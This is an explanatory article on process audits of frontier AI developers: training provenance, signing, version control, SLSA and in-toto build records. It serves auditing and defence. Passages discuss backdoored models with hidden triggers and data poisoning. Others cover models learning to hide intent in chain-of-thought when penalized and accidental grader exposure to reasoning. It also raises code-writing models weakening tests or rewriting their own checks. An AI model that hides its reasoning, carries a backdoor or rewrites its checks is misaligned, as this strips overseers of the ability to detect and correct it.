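# Auditing how frontier AI models are built, stored and released

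## What a process audit of a model developer looks at

A process audit is an independent check of how a company makes something. The auditor mainly examines records and controls, whereas a product test examines the finished product. In AI, the company is a developer that trains and releases a model, and the product is a set of files containing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader audit for the most capable models, in which outside experts with deep access to non-public information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against standards. Checking how the developer builds, stores and releases its models is one part of that audit.

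The auditor checks whether the model that customers now use was built from the inputs and steps the developer has on record, and whether it is the same model the developer tested and approved.

### From inputs to the served model

A training run is the computation that turns code, data and settings into weights. Commercial developers publish little about their training runs. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is easier to follow because Ai2 released the data, code and intermediate results along with the final weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the timetable for the version with 32 billion weights.

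During pretraining, the first stage, the model learned to predict text from 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). This took about 9.5 days on 512 processors and another 35 days on 1,024, including restarts after crashes. The team then did "midtraining" on more selective data, in two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, and merged the resulting weights. A further stage of about a day taught the model to handle long documents. Post-training took roughly nine more days and consisted of fine-tuning on example answers, tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The team ran each of these stages several times with different settings. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model.

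Many things in that history could go wrong without anyone noticing. After every crash, somebody has to restart the run from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, and could choose the wrong one. The merge means the final model comes from two earlier models, where a reader of the documentation might assume it comes from one. Running each stage several times also leaves several candidate models on disk, and somebody picked one of them.

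Provenance is the record of which inputs and steps produced a file. An auditor would welcome company records as exact as those in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that retrained the later stages of Ai2's earlier OLMo 2 model. The study lists its starting point as the checkpoint at step 1,907,359, which held the weights and the state of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. For the post-training stages, it identifies each data set by a code that points to a single version. It also notes that the software restored no random-number state from the checkpoint.

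Evaluation and approval come next, and overlap with training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes tests on several "snapshots" taken during training. Anthropic bases its final judgement of dangerous capabilities on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. A "helpful-only" version without safeguards also exists during training. A developer may therefore have several closely related models at the time of approval, and the approval is meaningful only if it applies to the right one.

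The product a customer uses includes more than the model's weights. Engineers often quantize a model before serving it, which means storing its numbers at lower precision to save memory and time. This can change the model's answers even though its name stays the same. The operator may also add a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's words. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt of its claude.ai service made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than the same weights did through the programming interface with no system prompt.

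### Hashes, signatures and attestations

Three tools link records to files. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice it changes if any bit of the file changes. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a given key approved a given file. An attestation is a signed statement from a person, a build system or a chip that a particular step took place.

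CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI, sorts the claims a developer can sign. An integrity claim ties a model to a hash, a provenance claim ties it to a process and a set of inputs, and a property claim ties it to some quality such as a test score. Since a large model consists of many files, CoSAI recommends hashing each one, listing the hashes in a manifest and signing the manifest. The chip maker NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025.

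Outsiders can check some of these claims much more easily than others. Anyone who holds the files can check an integrity claim by recomputing the hashes. Holding the files doesn't help with a provenance claim, because the signature proves only who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since. The statement may still be false. CoSAI accepts this. Under its scheme, a user decides whether to trust the signer, believes what the signer has signed, and trusts the signer less if a claim turns out to be untrue, so the scheme works only if somebody discovers the false claims.

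Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5 makes a simple claim about provenance by listing "Model dependencies" as "Not applicable". Nothing suggests that the claim is wrong, but a hash of the weights could neither confirm nor refute it. An auditor with access to the training records could try to verify it.

### Process audit and product test

Software engineers drew this distinction long ago. *Chapter 6* of SWEBOK, a standard guide to software engineering, covers configuration management, which means tracking exactly which versions of which parts make up a system, and describes two formal audits. A functional configuration audit checks whether the software is consistent with its specification, and relies heavily on test results. A physical configuration audit checks whether the documentation matches the software as the team built it. *SWE-084*, NASA's guidance on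 these audits, has project managers determine the correct version of each item and verify that it conforms to the records that define it.

A process audit of a model developer most resembles the physical audit, but it also covers the whole of training. It examines four controls. Version control is meant to show exactly which code, data and settings existed at any moment, and who changed them. Build control is meant to show that only the recorded inputs and steps produced the weights. Integrity protection is meant to show that nobody has altered the weights since a known point. Release identification is meant to show that the model offered under a given name is the one the developer tested and approved.

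Testing a model is indispensable, but it covers only the inputs that the testers thought to try. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, cite earlier work in which a maliciously trained model passed standard validation and still responded to inputs the attacker had chosen. Brundage and colleagues add that harm can come from a model that a company uses only internally, and that hardware and governance also contribute to risk. A process audit is not enough on its own either, because a developer can keep perfect records of making a dangerous model.

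Auditors using the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* check whether a provider's audit management covers training, validation, deployment and updates.

### What an auditor can read

Auditors can inspect much of what goes into a model. Cesarano and Monperrus call artifacts such as training scripts, prompt templates and serving configurations "symbolic", meaning that a competent person can work out their behaviour by reading them or regenerating them from source. If a developer changes one line of a system prompt, a reviewer can compare the old line with the new one and assess the difference.

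Checkpoints belong to the other class, "trained" artifacts, and so does anything derived from them, such as merged or quantized versions. Their behaviour depends on learned numbers, and nobody can infer it by inspection alone. Suppose one checkpoint of a model has had an extra day of ordinary training, and somebody has trained a hidden trigger into another. A computer can list every number that differs between them, but the list would run to billions of entries, and reading it wouldn't tell a reviewer which one has the trigger. Researchers do study the insides of models, and Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5 includes such analyses, but these are experiments on the model, not line-by-line reviews.

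Training data is mostly text, so a person can read any given page of it, but no audit team will read 5.5 trillion tokens. Even small amounts of corrupted data can matter. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a finding that corrupting 0.01% of the training data was enough to plant a backdoor in one type of model.

These records therefore matter more than they do in ordinary software. If a software company loses its build log, it can in principle rebuild the program and get a new log. But Cesarano and Monperrus argue that the record made during a training run is the only authoritative account of where a checkpoint came from.

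### Rebuilding software as a check

Ordinary programs pose a milder version of the same problem. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, an executable file that people mostly can't read. Someone who tampers with that step can change the binary without leaving any sign in the source. In 2020 it was reported that attackers had done this to SolarWinds, a maker of network software, by inserting malicious code into its Orion product while it was being built. The attack led to a severe breach at several branches of the US government.

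One defence is the reproducible build. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) defines a build process as reproducible if, given the same source version and build dependencies, every build gives bit-for-bit identical results whatever the environment. The original builder publishes a record of the source version, the exact version of every tool and library, and the hash of the output. An independent party then fetches the source, reconstructs the environment from the record, builds the program and compares hashes. If the hashes match, the binary came from that source. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Reproducible Build* reserves the term "verified" for a build that has passed such an independent check. If several parties do the check and publish signed results, an attacker would have to corrupt many builders at once. A match doesn't show that the source itself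 is harmless, but people can read the source to look for harmful code.

Making builds reproducible took years of dull work, as the blog post *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) recounts. When volunteers first rebuilt the packages of Debian, a large free operating system, in September 2013, 24% came out identical. The figure is now around 96% under controlled conditions. The obstacles were mostly trivial, such as a tool that wrote the current date into its output. In May 2026, Debian began to block new packages from moving towards release if nobody can reproduce them, according to its *bits from the release team* (2026).

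The rise from 24% to 96% also made failed comparisons more informative. A mismatch is a reason to investigate when nearly all packages match, but it gives the checker almost no information when three in four fail for innocent reasons.

An auditor can't check weights by repeating the training and comparing hashes, because tiny variations in the arithmetic build up over a long run and produce different weights even with the same procedure on the same machines. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that if an auditor retrained a suspect model on clean equipment and got a different hash, the mismatch would prove nothing. (Retraining a model like Olmo 3 would also take most of two months on about a thousand processors.) They suggest comparing hashes only for steps that repeat exactly, such as preparing the data or converting file formats, and relying on evidence about the process for the training step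 itself.

### Mistakes, tampering and false statements

An audit might have to detect an honest mistake, tampering by an insider or an intruder, or a false statement by the developer. A control that works well against one of these can be useless against another.

NASA's guidance gives an example of an honest mistake: a team updates a component but forgets to update its version in the project's records, so a build ends up with mismatched parts. A similar mistake could happen with a model if a run crashes and an engineer restarts it with version 6 of a data set, though the approved plan and the model's documentation both name version 7. An auditor can find the mismatch by comparing the hash of the loaded data, recorded in the job's log, with the hash of version 7. The check takes little effort, and it works because nobody has altered the records to make the log and the documentation agree.

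A contractor with access to storage could wait until training is over and swap the weights for a copy that obeys a secret phrase. The log and the documentation would still agree, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the swap. A hash of the weights would reveal it if the developer signed the hash when training ended and the contractor can't reach the signing key. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication, since an insider could act in the interval.

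An intruder who gets in early enough to corrupt the training cluster is harder to catch, because the developer will hash and sign weights that are already bad, and every later check will pass. Something similar happened in ordinary software early in 2026, when attackers compromised the build pipeline of LiteLLM, a software library used with language models, and published a release that stole passwords and keys. Cesarano and Monperrus classify the attack as a case in which a legitimate build system produces malicious code with valid signatures.

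When a developer makes a false statement, the developer is the adversary. Suppose a company tells hospitals that it kept the questions of a medical benchmark out of its training data, when it actually put them in. Its staff leave the file with the questions off the list of data files and edit the log to match. Then they hash the list, sign it and cite the hash in the documentation. When the auditor repeats the comparison that caught the Sunday-night slip, the records agree, and the signature is valid because the company holds the key. The comparison exposed the engineer's mistake because those records were produced separately, but here the company wrote all of them.

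To get further, the auditor needs evidence that the developer could not have rewritten, or did not think to rewrite, such as a hash lodged with an outsider before the question arose. Even a modest audit makes lying harder, because the developer has to forge each additional record and probably let one more employee know. But such an audit falls far short of real assurance. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers, and an auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026 they put the best current practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

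## Version control of code, data and settings

An auditor who wants records that a developer could not quietly rewrite can start with the code, because software teams solved part of this problem long ago. Programmers keep the history of their code in a version-control system, usually Git. Each time a programmer saves a set of changes, Git makes a commit, a record containing the author's name, the date, a short message, a hash identifying a snapshot of the files and the hash of the previous commit. Git then hashes the whole record and uses the result as the commit's name.

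### How commits form a chain

Suppose a team has made three commits to the code that scores a model's answers, with hashes A, B and C. Commit C contains the hash B, and commit B contains the hash A. If somebody changes one line in the oldest commit, its hash changes, and so do the hashes of the two commits after it. Nobody can alter an old commit and keep the latest hash, so C identifies the whole history up to that point.

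The team can still rewrite the history with ordinary Git commands, which programmers use to tidy up their work. A computer can quickly recompute the hashes, producing a new chain in which every hash is correct. An auditor who first sees the code after the rewrite has nothing to compare it with. But if an auditor received C in March and asks for it in June, the company must either produce the original history or admit that it can't.

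A developer could send its latest hash to an outsider every week. Any later change to history more than a week old would then be detectable. Sending the hash would cost almost nothing, and a hash reveals practically nothing about the code, so it's hard to see a good commercial reason to refuse.

The names and dates in a commit deserve less trust. Git accepts whatever the programmer's computer supplies, so a commit dated 3 March may really come from May. A hash lodged on 7 March settles that question, because the commit must have existed by then. For the name, a digital signature is better evidence. (Git has traditionally used a hash function called SHA-1, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Their attack requires preparing both files in advance, so it wouldn't let a company forge a match for an old commit afterwards, but newer versions of Git support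 a stronger function.)

A sound version history also doesn't prove that the training cluster ran the code in it. A company could show the auditor one copy and train from another, and ruling that out requires build control.

### What needs a version besides the code

Code determines a small part of what a model does, whereas ordinary software's behavior comes mostly from its code and libraries.

| Item | What the record has to fix | A change that the code's history would miss |
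|---|---|---|
| Training data | The exact files, by hash, and the proportions and order in which the run used them | A supplier cleans its text differently and delivers it under the old name |
| Filters and labels | The filter's settings, and the instructions given to the people who label examples | Labellers receive new advice on what counts as a harmful answer |
| Run settings | Learning rate, batch size, random seeds, number of processors, and every change during the run | An engineer lowers the learning rate by hand after a crash |
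| Reward functions and graders | The scoring code, the weights and prompt of any model that grades, and the code that assembles its input | A team swaps in a newer grading model halfway through |
| Base checkpoint | The hash of the starting weights and of the optimizer's state | Somebody overwrites a file called "latest" |
| System prompt | The full text, and the times at which it was live | An employee edits the live prompt directly |
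| Release thresholds | The tests, their versions, the pass marks and who set them | A manager moves a pass mark after seeing the results |

Data causes the most practical trouble. Git handles very large files poorly, so teams usually store the data elsewhere. Tools such as DVC and lakeFS give each state of a data set a fixed reference, so developers can record which state a training run used while other staff go on collecting and cleaning data. These tools only cover data that has already been collected. As Cesarano and Monperrus point out, an outside source, and the result of collecting from it, can change without notice to the developer. The collection software's retry policy also affects the data. If a crawler is changed to give up on a web page after two failed attempts instead of five, slow websites will drop out of the training data, even though the filters and training code are the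 same.

A hash is much easier to keep than the data itself. A developer may have to delete files because a licence has expired or somebody has asked for their personal data to be removed. The hash would still show that the data set had changed, but an auditor could no longer read the deleted files to see what the model learned from them.

Some parts of a model work only in combination, so recording each one separately isn't quite enough. For example, engineers sometimes adapt a model by training a small add-on, called an adapter, without changing the base weights. The adapter is valid only with the exact base checkpoint it was trained against, and Cesarano and Monperrus note that no dependency specification expresses this. They propose a lockfile, a single file used in ordinary software to list the exact version of every part in a working assembly.

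Release thresholds are easy to forget because they don't affect training. Suppose a company plans to release the best coding model that complies with fewer than 2% of harmful requests. Candidate X complies with 1.8%, while candidate Y codes better but complies with 2.4%. If a manager raises the limit to 2.5%, the company releases Y, even though nothing in the data, code or settings of either run has changed. There may be a good reason for the new limit, but the auditor needs to know that it was changed, who changed it and whether the test results were already available.

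### Models with several parents

A model's lineage is the chain or graph linking it to the data, code and earlier checkpoints it came from. A version of code routinely has several parents. When two programmers have worked separately, Git merges their work in a commit that records both parents, and a reviewer can see who wrote which lines.

A reviewer can't trace a given weight in a model back to a single source. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", so the student depends on both the teacher and the data set used for the imitation. A merged model such as Olmo 3 inherits from every checkpoint that went into it. If the merged model has a fault, an investigator has to check the records of every checkpoint, then the records of whatever those checkpoints came from.

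A model's lineage also includes the models that wrote some of its training text, though these are less obvious. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can both increase "controllability", roughly a model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning before it answers. The researchers use this as an imperfect sign that the reasoning will be harder to monitor. An auditor would therefore want to know which model wrote a set of problems and what instructions it had, which a label such as "synthetic maths problems, version 4" leaves out. Models that grade outputs during training also belong in the lineage, because their scores shape the weights even if none of their text enters the training data.

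A developer also needs to follow these links forwards. If it discovers in May that a model from January had learned to cheat, it has to find every later model trained on the January model's answers or scores. OpenAI has proposed that training pipelines make it easy to identify all such uses of a misaligned model, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

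The image data set LAION-5B shows what can happen without such a record. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material among its five billion image-text pairs. The observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the data set where feasible. But according to Cesarano and Monperrus, no software linked the data set to the models derived from it, so nobody could automatically list the affected models.

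Existing records each hold only part of the graph. Experiment trackers such as MLflow store the settings, data references and results of each run. Model cards describe a model's intended use and limits, and AI bills of materials list components, but both describe one item at a time. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto, two frameworks for signed records of how software was built, can't record the rest because they represent only steps that have a single parent and always give the same output.

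That claim seems a little too strong, because an in-toto record can list many input files with their hashes, so a developer could already record a merge of five checkpoints. But in-toto has no standard way to state that one input was the teacher and another the grader, or that repeating the step would give different weights. It also clearly falls short on policy decisions, such as the threshold used to approve candidate Y for release, which Cesarano and Monperrus want the graph to include.

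Even with a better format, companies could still withhold information. Licences may forbid a developer to disclose its data, training methods can be trade secrets, and disclosure may invite lawsuits. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest signed statements that disclose one property of a model's ancestry without the details, and they expect that regulation or contracts will eventually have to require some disclosures. A confidential audit avoids part of this problem, but only for ancestor models whose records the audited company holds.

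### Audit trails

Git can show that a grader changed on 9 June, but usually not why the company allowed the change or whether anyone objected. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes keeping that information in an audit trail, a chronological, tamper-evident log that records approvals, waivers (permissions to depart from a rule) and attestations alongside data versions, training runs and test results.

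If a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage, the complaint may arrive months later. Investigators then need to know which fine-tuned version was answering that day, which prompt template and settings it used, who had approved it, and whether anybody had applied an emergency fix. In many companies, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

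A developer that trains its own models would start the audit trail before pretraining, recording the source and licence of each part of the data, the filtering, the approval to start a large run and any exceptions granted for particular sources. When people's ratings guide the training, the developer would also record which reward model was built from them and which runs used that model. At release, it would add the evaluation that justified the decision to release, including the versions of the benchmarks and scripts.

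Ojewale and colleagues have also written an open-source library that sends such events from common training tools to a store that accepts additions but no changes. This is good evidence that the logging is feasible. It is less clear whether the logs would help a real investigation, because the bank and the hospital in their two scenarios are both invented. Staff might also record reasons that explain little, such as "approved, see meeting".

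A more serious limit is that the log protects an entry only after it arrives. If an employee changes a live system by a route that sends no event to the log, the change will be missing even though nobody has tampered with the log.

### The changes to Grok's prompt

Twice in 2025, xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, without approval. In February, users found that the prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk, who runs xAI, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone and that xAI had reversed it. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt, made early on 14 May, which directed Grok to give a specific response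 on a political topic.

The company already had a review process for prompt changes, but said somebody had circumvented it. It promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

A written rule requiring review of each change does little if the live system accepts unreviewed prompts. A stronger control would make the server refuse any prompt whose hash isn't on a signed list of approved versions, and would prevent people from signing their own changes. An auditor could test this in a few minutes by asking an engineer to push an unapproved prompt to a copy of the system. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders keep copies, so they would notice if xAI later rewrote the history, but it doesn't prove that Grok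 receives the published text.

### Testing a claim about graders

Grok's users could see that something was wrong. Many training mistakes, such as mishandling a model's reasoning, have no effect that users can see, so an auditor depends on the records to find them.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests or another model with instructions for scoring. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor it for signs of cheating because a model's intentions are often explicit there.

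OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) shows why graders should not see a model's reasoning. When the researchers penalized a model for "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued and the model learned to hide its intent. A grader that can see the reasoning might unintentionally have the same effect by giving lower scores to answers with suspicious reasoning.

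In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI hopes these documents will develop into safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation. One of the paper's guidelines is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

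An auditor can test a rule about what a developer should do only after the developer restates it as a claim about a particular run, such as "No automated grader in this run received any part of the chain of thought." Suppose the run had 300 kinds of task, written by a dozen teams, each with its own grader.

The auditor would begin with a list of every grader version and the tasks and training steps for which the run used it. For each version, the most important code is often the function that removes the reasoning from the full transcript and passes on the rest. If the function finds the reasoning by looking for a marker, and one team's tasks use a different marker, it will remove nothing from those tasks' transcripts. A claim that the grader never saw the reasoning would then be false, even if the scoring rules were flawless. If the grader is a model, the auditor also needs its prompt and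 the hash of its weights.

The auditor should also compare the run settings in the approved file with those the job actually loaded, including after every restart. For example, the graders' code might hide the reasoning by default, but an engineer might have switched on an option to include it while looking for a bug.

Approvals should name exact versions. If a manager approved "the grader for office tasks" on 2 June and the team changed it on 9 June, the approval doesn't cover the later version. According to IT之家, OpenAI's guidelines would have several senior managers review a safety case, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, and each could veto the run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to outside customers. It also states that the company's determinations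 "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, so an auditor would have to ask which ones were.

All of this shows what the graders should have received, but only the log can show what they did receive. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends keeping transcripts of its agents in write-once storage, which nobody can edit later. Those transcripts are useful, but they record what the model wrote, not what the grader was given. To test this claim, the auditor needs the exact text that went into the grader, saved at the time. The auditor, not the developer, should then pick random episodes from every kind of task and search each input for passages from the reasoning. The sample should cover every kind of task because a mistake by one team might affect only that team's tasks.

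Another test doesn't depend on reading. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests changing only the chain of thought in recorded episodes and running the grader again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual variation, the reasoning is reaching the grader. A computer can run this test on thousands of episodes, provided the developer has kept each old grader in a form that still runs.

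Even if every test came out clean, the reasoning could have influenced training in another way. For example, a monitor might read the chain of thought and flag episodes in which the model plans to cheat, and an engineer might then delete those episodes from the training data. No grader would have seen the reasoning, but training would now favour models that cheat without writing it down. The auditor would find this in the data filters and the record of decisions made during the run. Redwood Research raises the further difficulty that models sometimes do part of their thinking in the answer itself, which the grader has to see.

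Outside assessors have begun to get some of the necessary records. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, and the blogger thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on the evaluation, assessors receive checkpoints, source code, training data and documentation, and can talk to the engineers. One of the four organizations, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months to test claims that include "Training did not incentivize subversion", with access to records of interventions in training. The blogger welcomes this but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The shortfall could matter a lot for the grader claim, because Apollo's access covers "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data. A developer that chose which grader logs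 were relevant could leave out the faulty ones, perhaps without knowing it.

### Disclosed failures

Anthropic disclosed that this separation failed during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, when a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of episodes. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed it. According to a passage quoted in a comment on Redwood's post, the error occurred in three kinds of task: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems.

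An earlier, separate error of the same type affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. The chain of thought was also exposed with the older Opus 4, apparently because the company had not decided whether to avoid this.

Redwood relies on Anthropic's disclosures and doesn't explain how the company found either error. It estimates that checking 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the 8% error, as long as the checker knew what to look for. The arithmetic supports this, since a truly random sample of 100 would miss an error of that size only about once in 4,000 attempts. But the same sample would have at most a 1% chance of catching the earlier error. Altering the reasoning automatically across many episodes would be much more likely to catch that one, especially with extra attention to the end of the run.

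Redwood thinks one person should have been able to notice the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 within a few hours, and that a couple of weeks' work would have produced a fairly reliable check for later models. Redwood acknowledges that it is speculating about events inside Anthropic, but guesses that many groups built tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for making sure that all of them hid the reasoning. If so, good version control within each team would not have prevented the error.

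The damage may have been modest. Redwood notes that Anthropic's risk report relied little on reading the chain of thought, and one of its researchers guesses that these accidents are not the main reason Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. However, Redwood warns that if a developer uses an affected model's reasoning to start training a new one, the new model could also learn to hide its reasoning. An auditor would have no reason to suspect this unless the new model's lineage record listed the old one.

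The Opus 4 case is different because nobody had made a rule, so version control could not show a departure from one. Before looking at any grader, the auditor should ask for the written requirement and the date it took effect.

### Review when models write the code

Approval of a change is a useful check only if the approver understands the change. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. This self-reported figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the decisions, since engineers may still have chosen what to build, rejected several attempts and tested the result. Even so, auditors can now infer less from a record of approval than they used to.

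Two people had normally thought about a change when one engineer wrote it and another approved it, but when a model writes it, the reviewer may be the only person who has read it, and may not have read much of it. An engineer who approves 40 changes in a four-hour afternoon has an average of six minutes for each. In 2025 OpenAI already considered it "impractical—if not impossible" for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a superior programmer. Redwood Research expects mistakes like the exposed reasoning to become more likely as AI systems take over more of the development work, because current systems mainly try to do well in ways that somebody might check.

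An auditor could measure how carefully changes are reviewed rather than just count approvals. Git and the tools around it record the size of each change and the time between the request and the approval, so hurried approvals are easy to find. The auditor should also ask whether a person or a model reviewed the code, and whether the reviewing model also wrote it, since it might then miss its own mistakes. With the company's consent, the auditor could plant some harmless faults and count how many the reviewers catch. Each commit should name the model and version that wrote the code, because otherwise the history will credit an engineer with the model's work. If that version is later found to have often weakened tests, the company will need to find everything it changed.

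No company will read all of its generated code line by line, and most of it probably doesn't need that. The code that assembles grader inputs, filters data, loads checkpoints and applies release thresholds is a small part of the total, and version-control services can require a named person's approval before anyone changes those files. Automated tests can cover more. To check that a grader doesn't see the chain of thought, a developer could alter the chain of thought in a few hundred recorded episodes each time someone proposes a change to the grader, and block the change if the scores differ. This would catch a line that passes the reasoning to the grader, even if a hurried reviewer missed it. A person should control the test, because otherwise the model that writes the grader could rewrite the test too.

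## Build control of the training run

Build control has to tie the finished weights to the recorded code, data and settings, because a version history can't show what a training cluster ran. Software companies already do this for ordinary programs, and two of the frameworks they use, SLSA and in-toto, are a sensible place to start.

### Levels of assurance in SLSA

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for how far a file's build record can be trusted. Version 1.2 is current, according to SLSA's *Tracks*, and has one track for source code and one for builds. SLSA's *Build* describes the build track's four levels.

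Level 0 requires nothing. At Level 1, the build platform automatically writes a provenance record that names the builder, the process and the main inputs. The record is trivial to forge, but it helps catch mistakes, such as a release built from a commit that isn't in the official repository. At Level 2, a hosted platform writes and signs the record itself. If anyone changes the file afterwards, it no longer matches the signature, and an employee can fake a record only by mounting a deliberate attack and risking their job. To guard against tampering during the build, Level 3 requires the platform to prevent builds from influencing one another and to keep its signing secrets inaccessible to user-written steps.

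None of the levels protects against a false statement by the developer. The SLSA specification doesn't cover organizations that deliberately produce malicious software, and it offers no solution to them for closed-source programs. This is a bigger gap for AI than for most software. An open-source project often builds on machines owned by another company, such as GitHub, which has little reason to lie for the project. A frontier developer that trains on its own cluster is both producer and builder, so it signs the record of its own training run.

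Each SLSA level also describes only a single build. The last day of fine-tuning could earn Level 3 even if the base checkpoint has no record. SLSA's designers accepted this so that teams could improve without waiting for their suppliers, but an auditor therefore has to check each stage of training separately.

### Signed steps in in-toto

SLSA specifies what a build record should contain and recommends in-toto as the format. Researchers at New York University's engineering school developed in-toto, and CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, has given it the foundation's highest maturity level (CNCF, 2025). SecurityBrief US reports that the main specification reached version 1.0 in June 2023. The format for individual attestations is versioned separately. Release notes reproduced on GitLab list it as version 1.2.0, and in-toto's maintainers still describe it as under development.

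in-toto's *Getting started* explains the procedure. The project's owner signs a layout, which lists the steps, who may perform each one, and which files each step may use and produce. Whoever performs a step signs a "link" file that records the command and the files before and after. A verifier then checks that the right key signed each step and that the files coming out of one step match those going into the next.

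For a model, the layout might assign a data team to filter and tokenize the text, a second team to pretrain on the result, and a third to fine-tune. If someone swaps the tokenized files before pretraining starts, the files used for training won't match the ones the data team signed for, and verification will fail.

Two defaults could mislead an auditor. The tool records only the files that its operator names, so if a training job reads an extra folder of text, the link file won't show it. A layout also allows any file that no rule forbids, so the documentation recommends ending the rules for most steps with one that forbids all other files. An auditor should check for that rule and compare the link file with the storage system's log of what the job read.

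### A provenance record for one run

The parts of a software build seem to map easily onto a training run. The cluster acts as the builder, and the toolchain is the container (the packaged software environment a job runs in) plus the processors' drivers. A data manifest, which lists the data files and their hashes, replaces the source code, and the output is a checkpoint.

The manifest is the weakest of these matches because SLSA defines source as something people directly wrote or reviewed, and nobody reviews a whole pretraining data set. A manifest can show which text a run used without anyone knowing what that text contains.

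This table fills in the provenance format from SLSA for one invented stretch of pretraining.

| Field | Contents for a training run | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| buildType | The procedure and the settings it accepts | Pretraining, procedure 4 |
| externalParameters | Everything a person sets, including the code version, the configuration and any change by hand | Learning rate a third lower from step 211,200; one batch of data skipped |
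| internalParameters | Whatever the cluster's own software decides | 1,024 processors; checkpoint split into 64 pieces |
| resolvedDependencies | Hashes of the container, drivers, data manifest, tokenizer and starting checkpoint | Checkpoint at step 211,200, with the states of the optimizer and random-number generators |
| builder | The cluster, its software versions and the people who run it | Cluster B, infrastructure team |
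| metadata | Job number, start and finish | Job 88117, 3 to 9 March |
| byproducts | Hashes of logs and of checkpoints saved along the way | Log of 14 processor failures |
| subject | Hashes of all the output files | Checkpoint at step 260,000 |

Ojewale and colleagues want a pretraining record to contain enough of the configuration to reproduce the run. Exact reproduction is usually not possible, so a more practical test is whether an engineer who didn't work on the run could restart it from the record alone. That engineer would need the optimizer's state and the run's position in the data, which have no counterpart in an ordinary software build.

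Developers can add their own fields to the format, but verifiers ignore fields they don't recognize. If developers listed manual changes in an added field, a verifier might ignore the list and approve a run it should reject. Those changes belong in the external parameters, which verifiers must check and where they should reject anything unexpected.

A model with several parents causes less trouble. Each entry in the dependencies field can be annotated, so a developer could mark one checkpoint as the teacher and another as the grader. Companies would still have to agree on names for these roles.

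### Restarts and changes made by hand

In SLSA's model of a build, someone submits a job and the platform runs it. But a training run can last for weeks, with people intervening while it runs.

Changing the number of processors partway through training, as happened during Olmo 3's pretraining, can make an unchanged model look different to an auditor. A large model's weights and optimizer state don't fit on one processor, so the software splits them into pieces called shards and often saves them that way. Moving to twice as many processors can change how the checkpoint is split. The saved values stay the same, but the files' hashes change. The developer can prevent this false alarm by recording the re-sharding as a separate step. Re-sharding involves no training, so the auditor can repeat it and should get the same files.

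Interventions by engineers are harder to handle. Suppose training becomes unstable at step 212,000, and the engineer on call goes back 800 steps, skips a batch of data and lowers the learning rate. All three choices affect the final weights, but none of them is in the configuration that managers approved. At Level 3, SLSA requires the external parameters to be complete, so that nobody outside the platform can influence the build in any other way, but an engineer with a terminal open on the cluster can.

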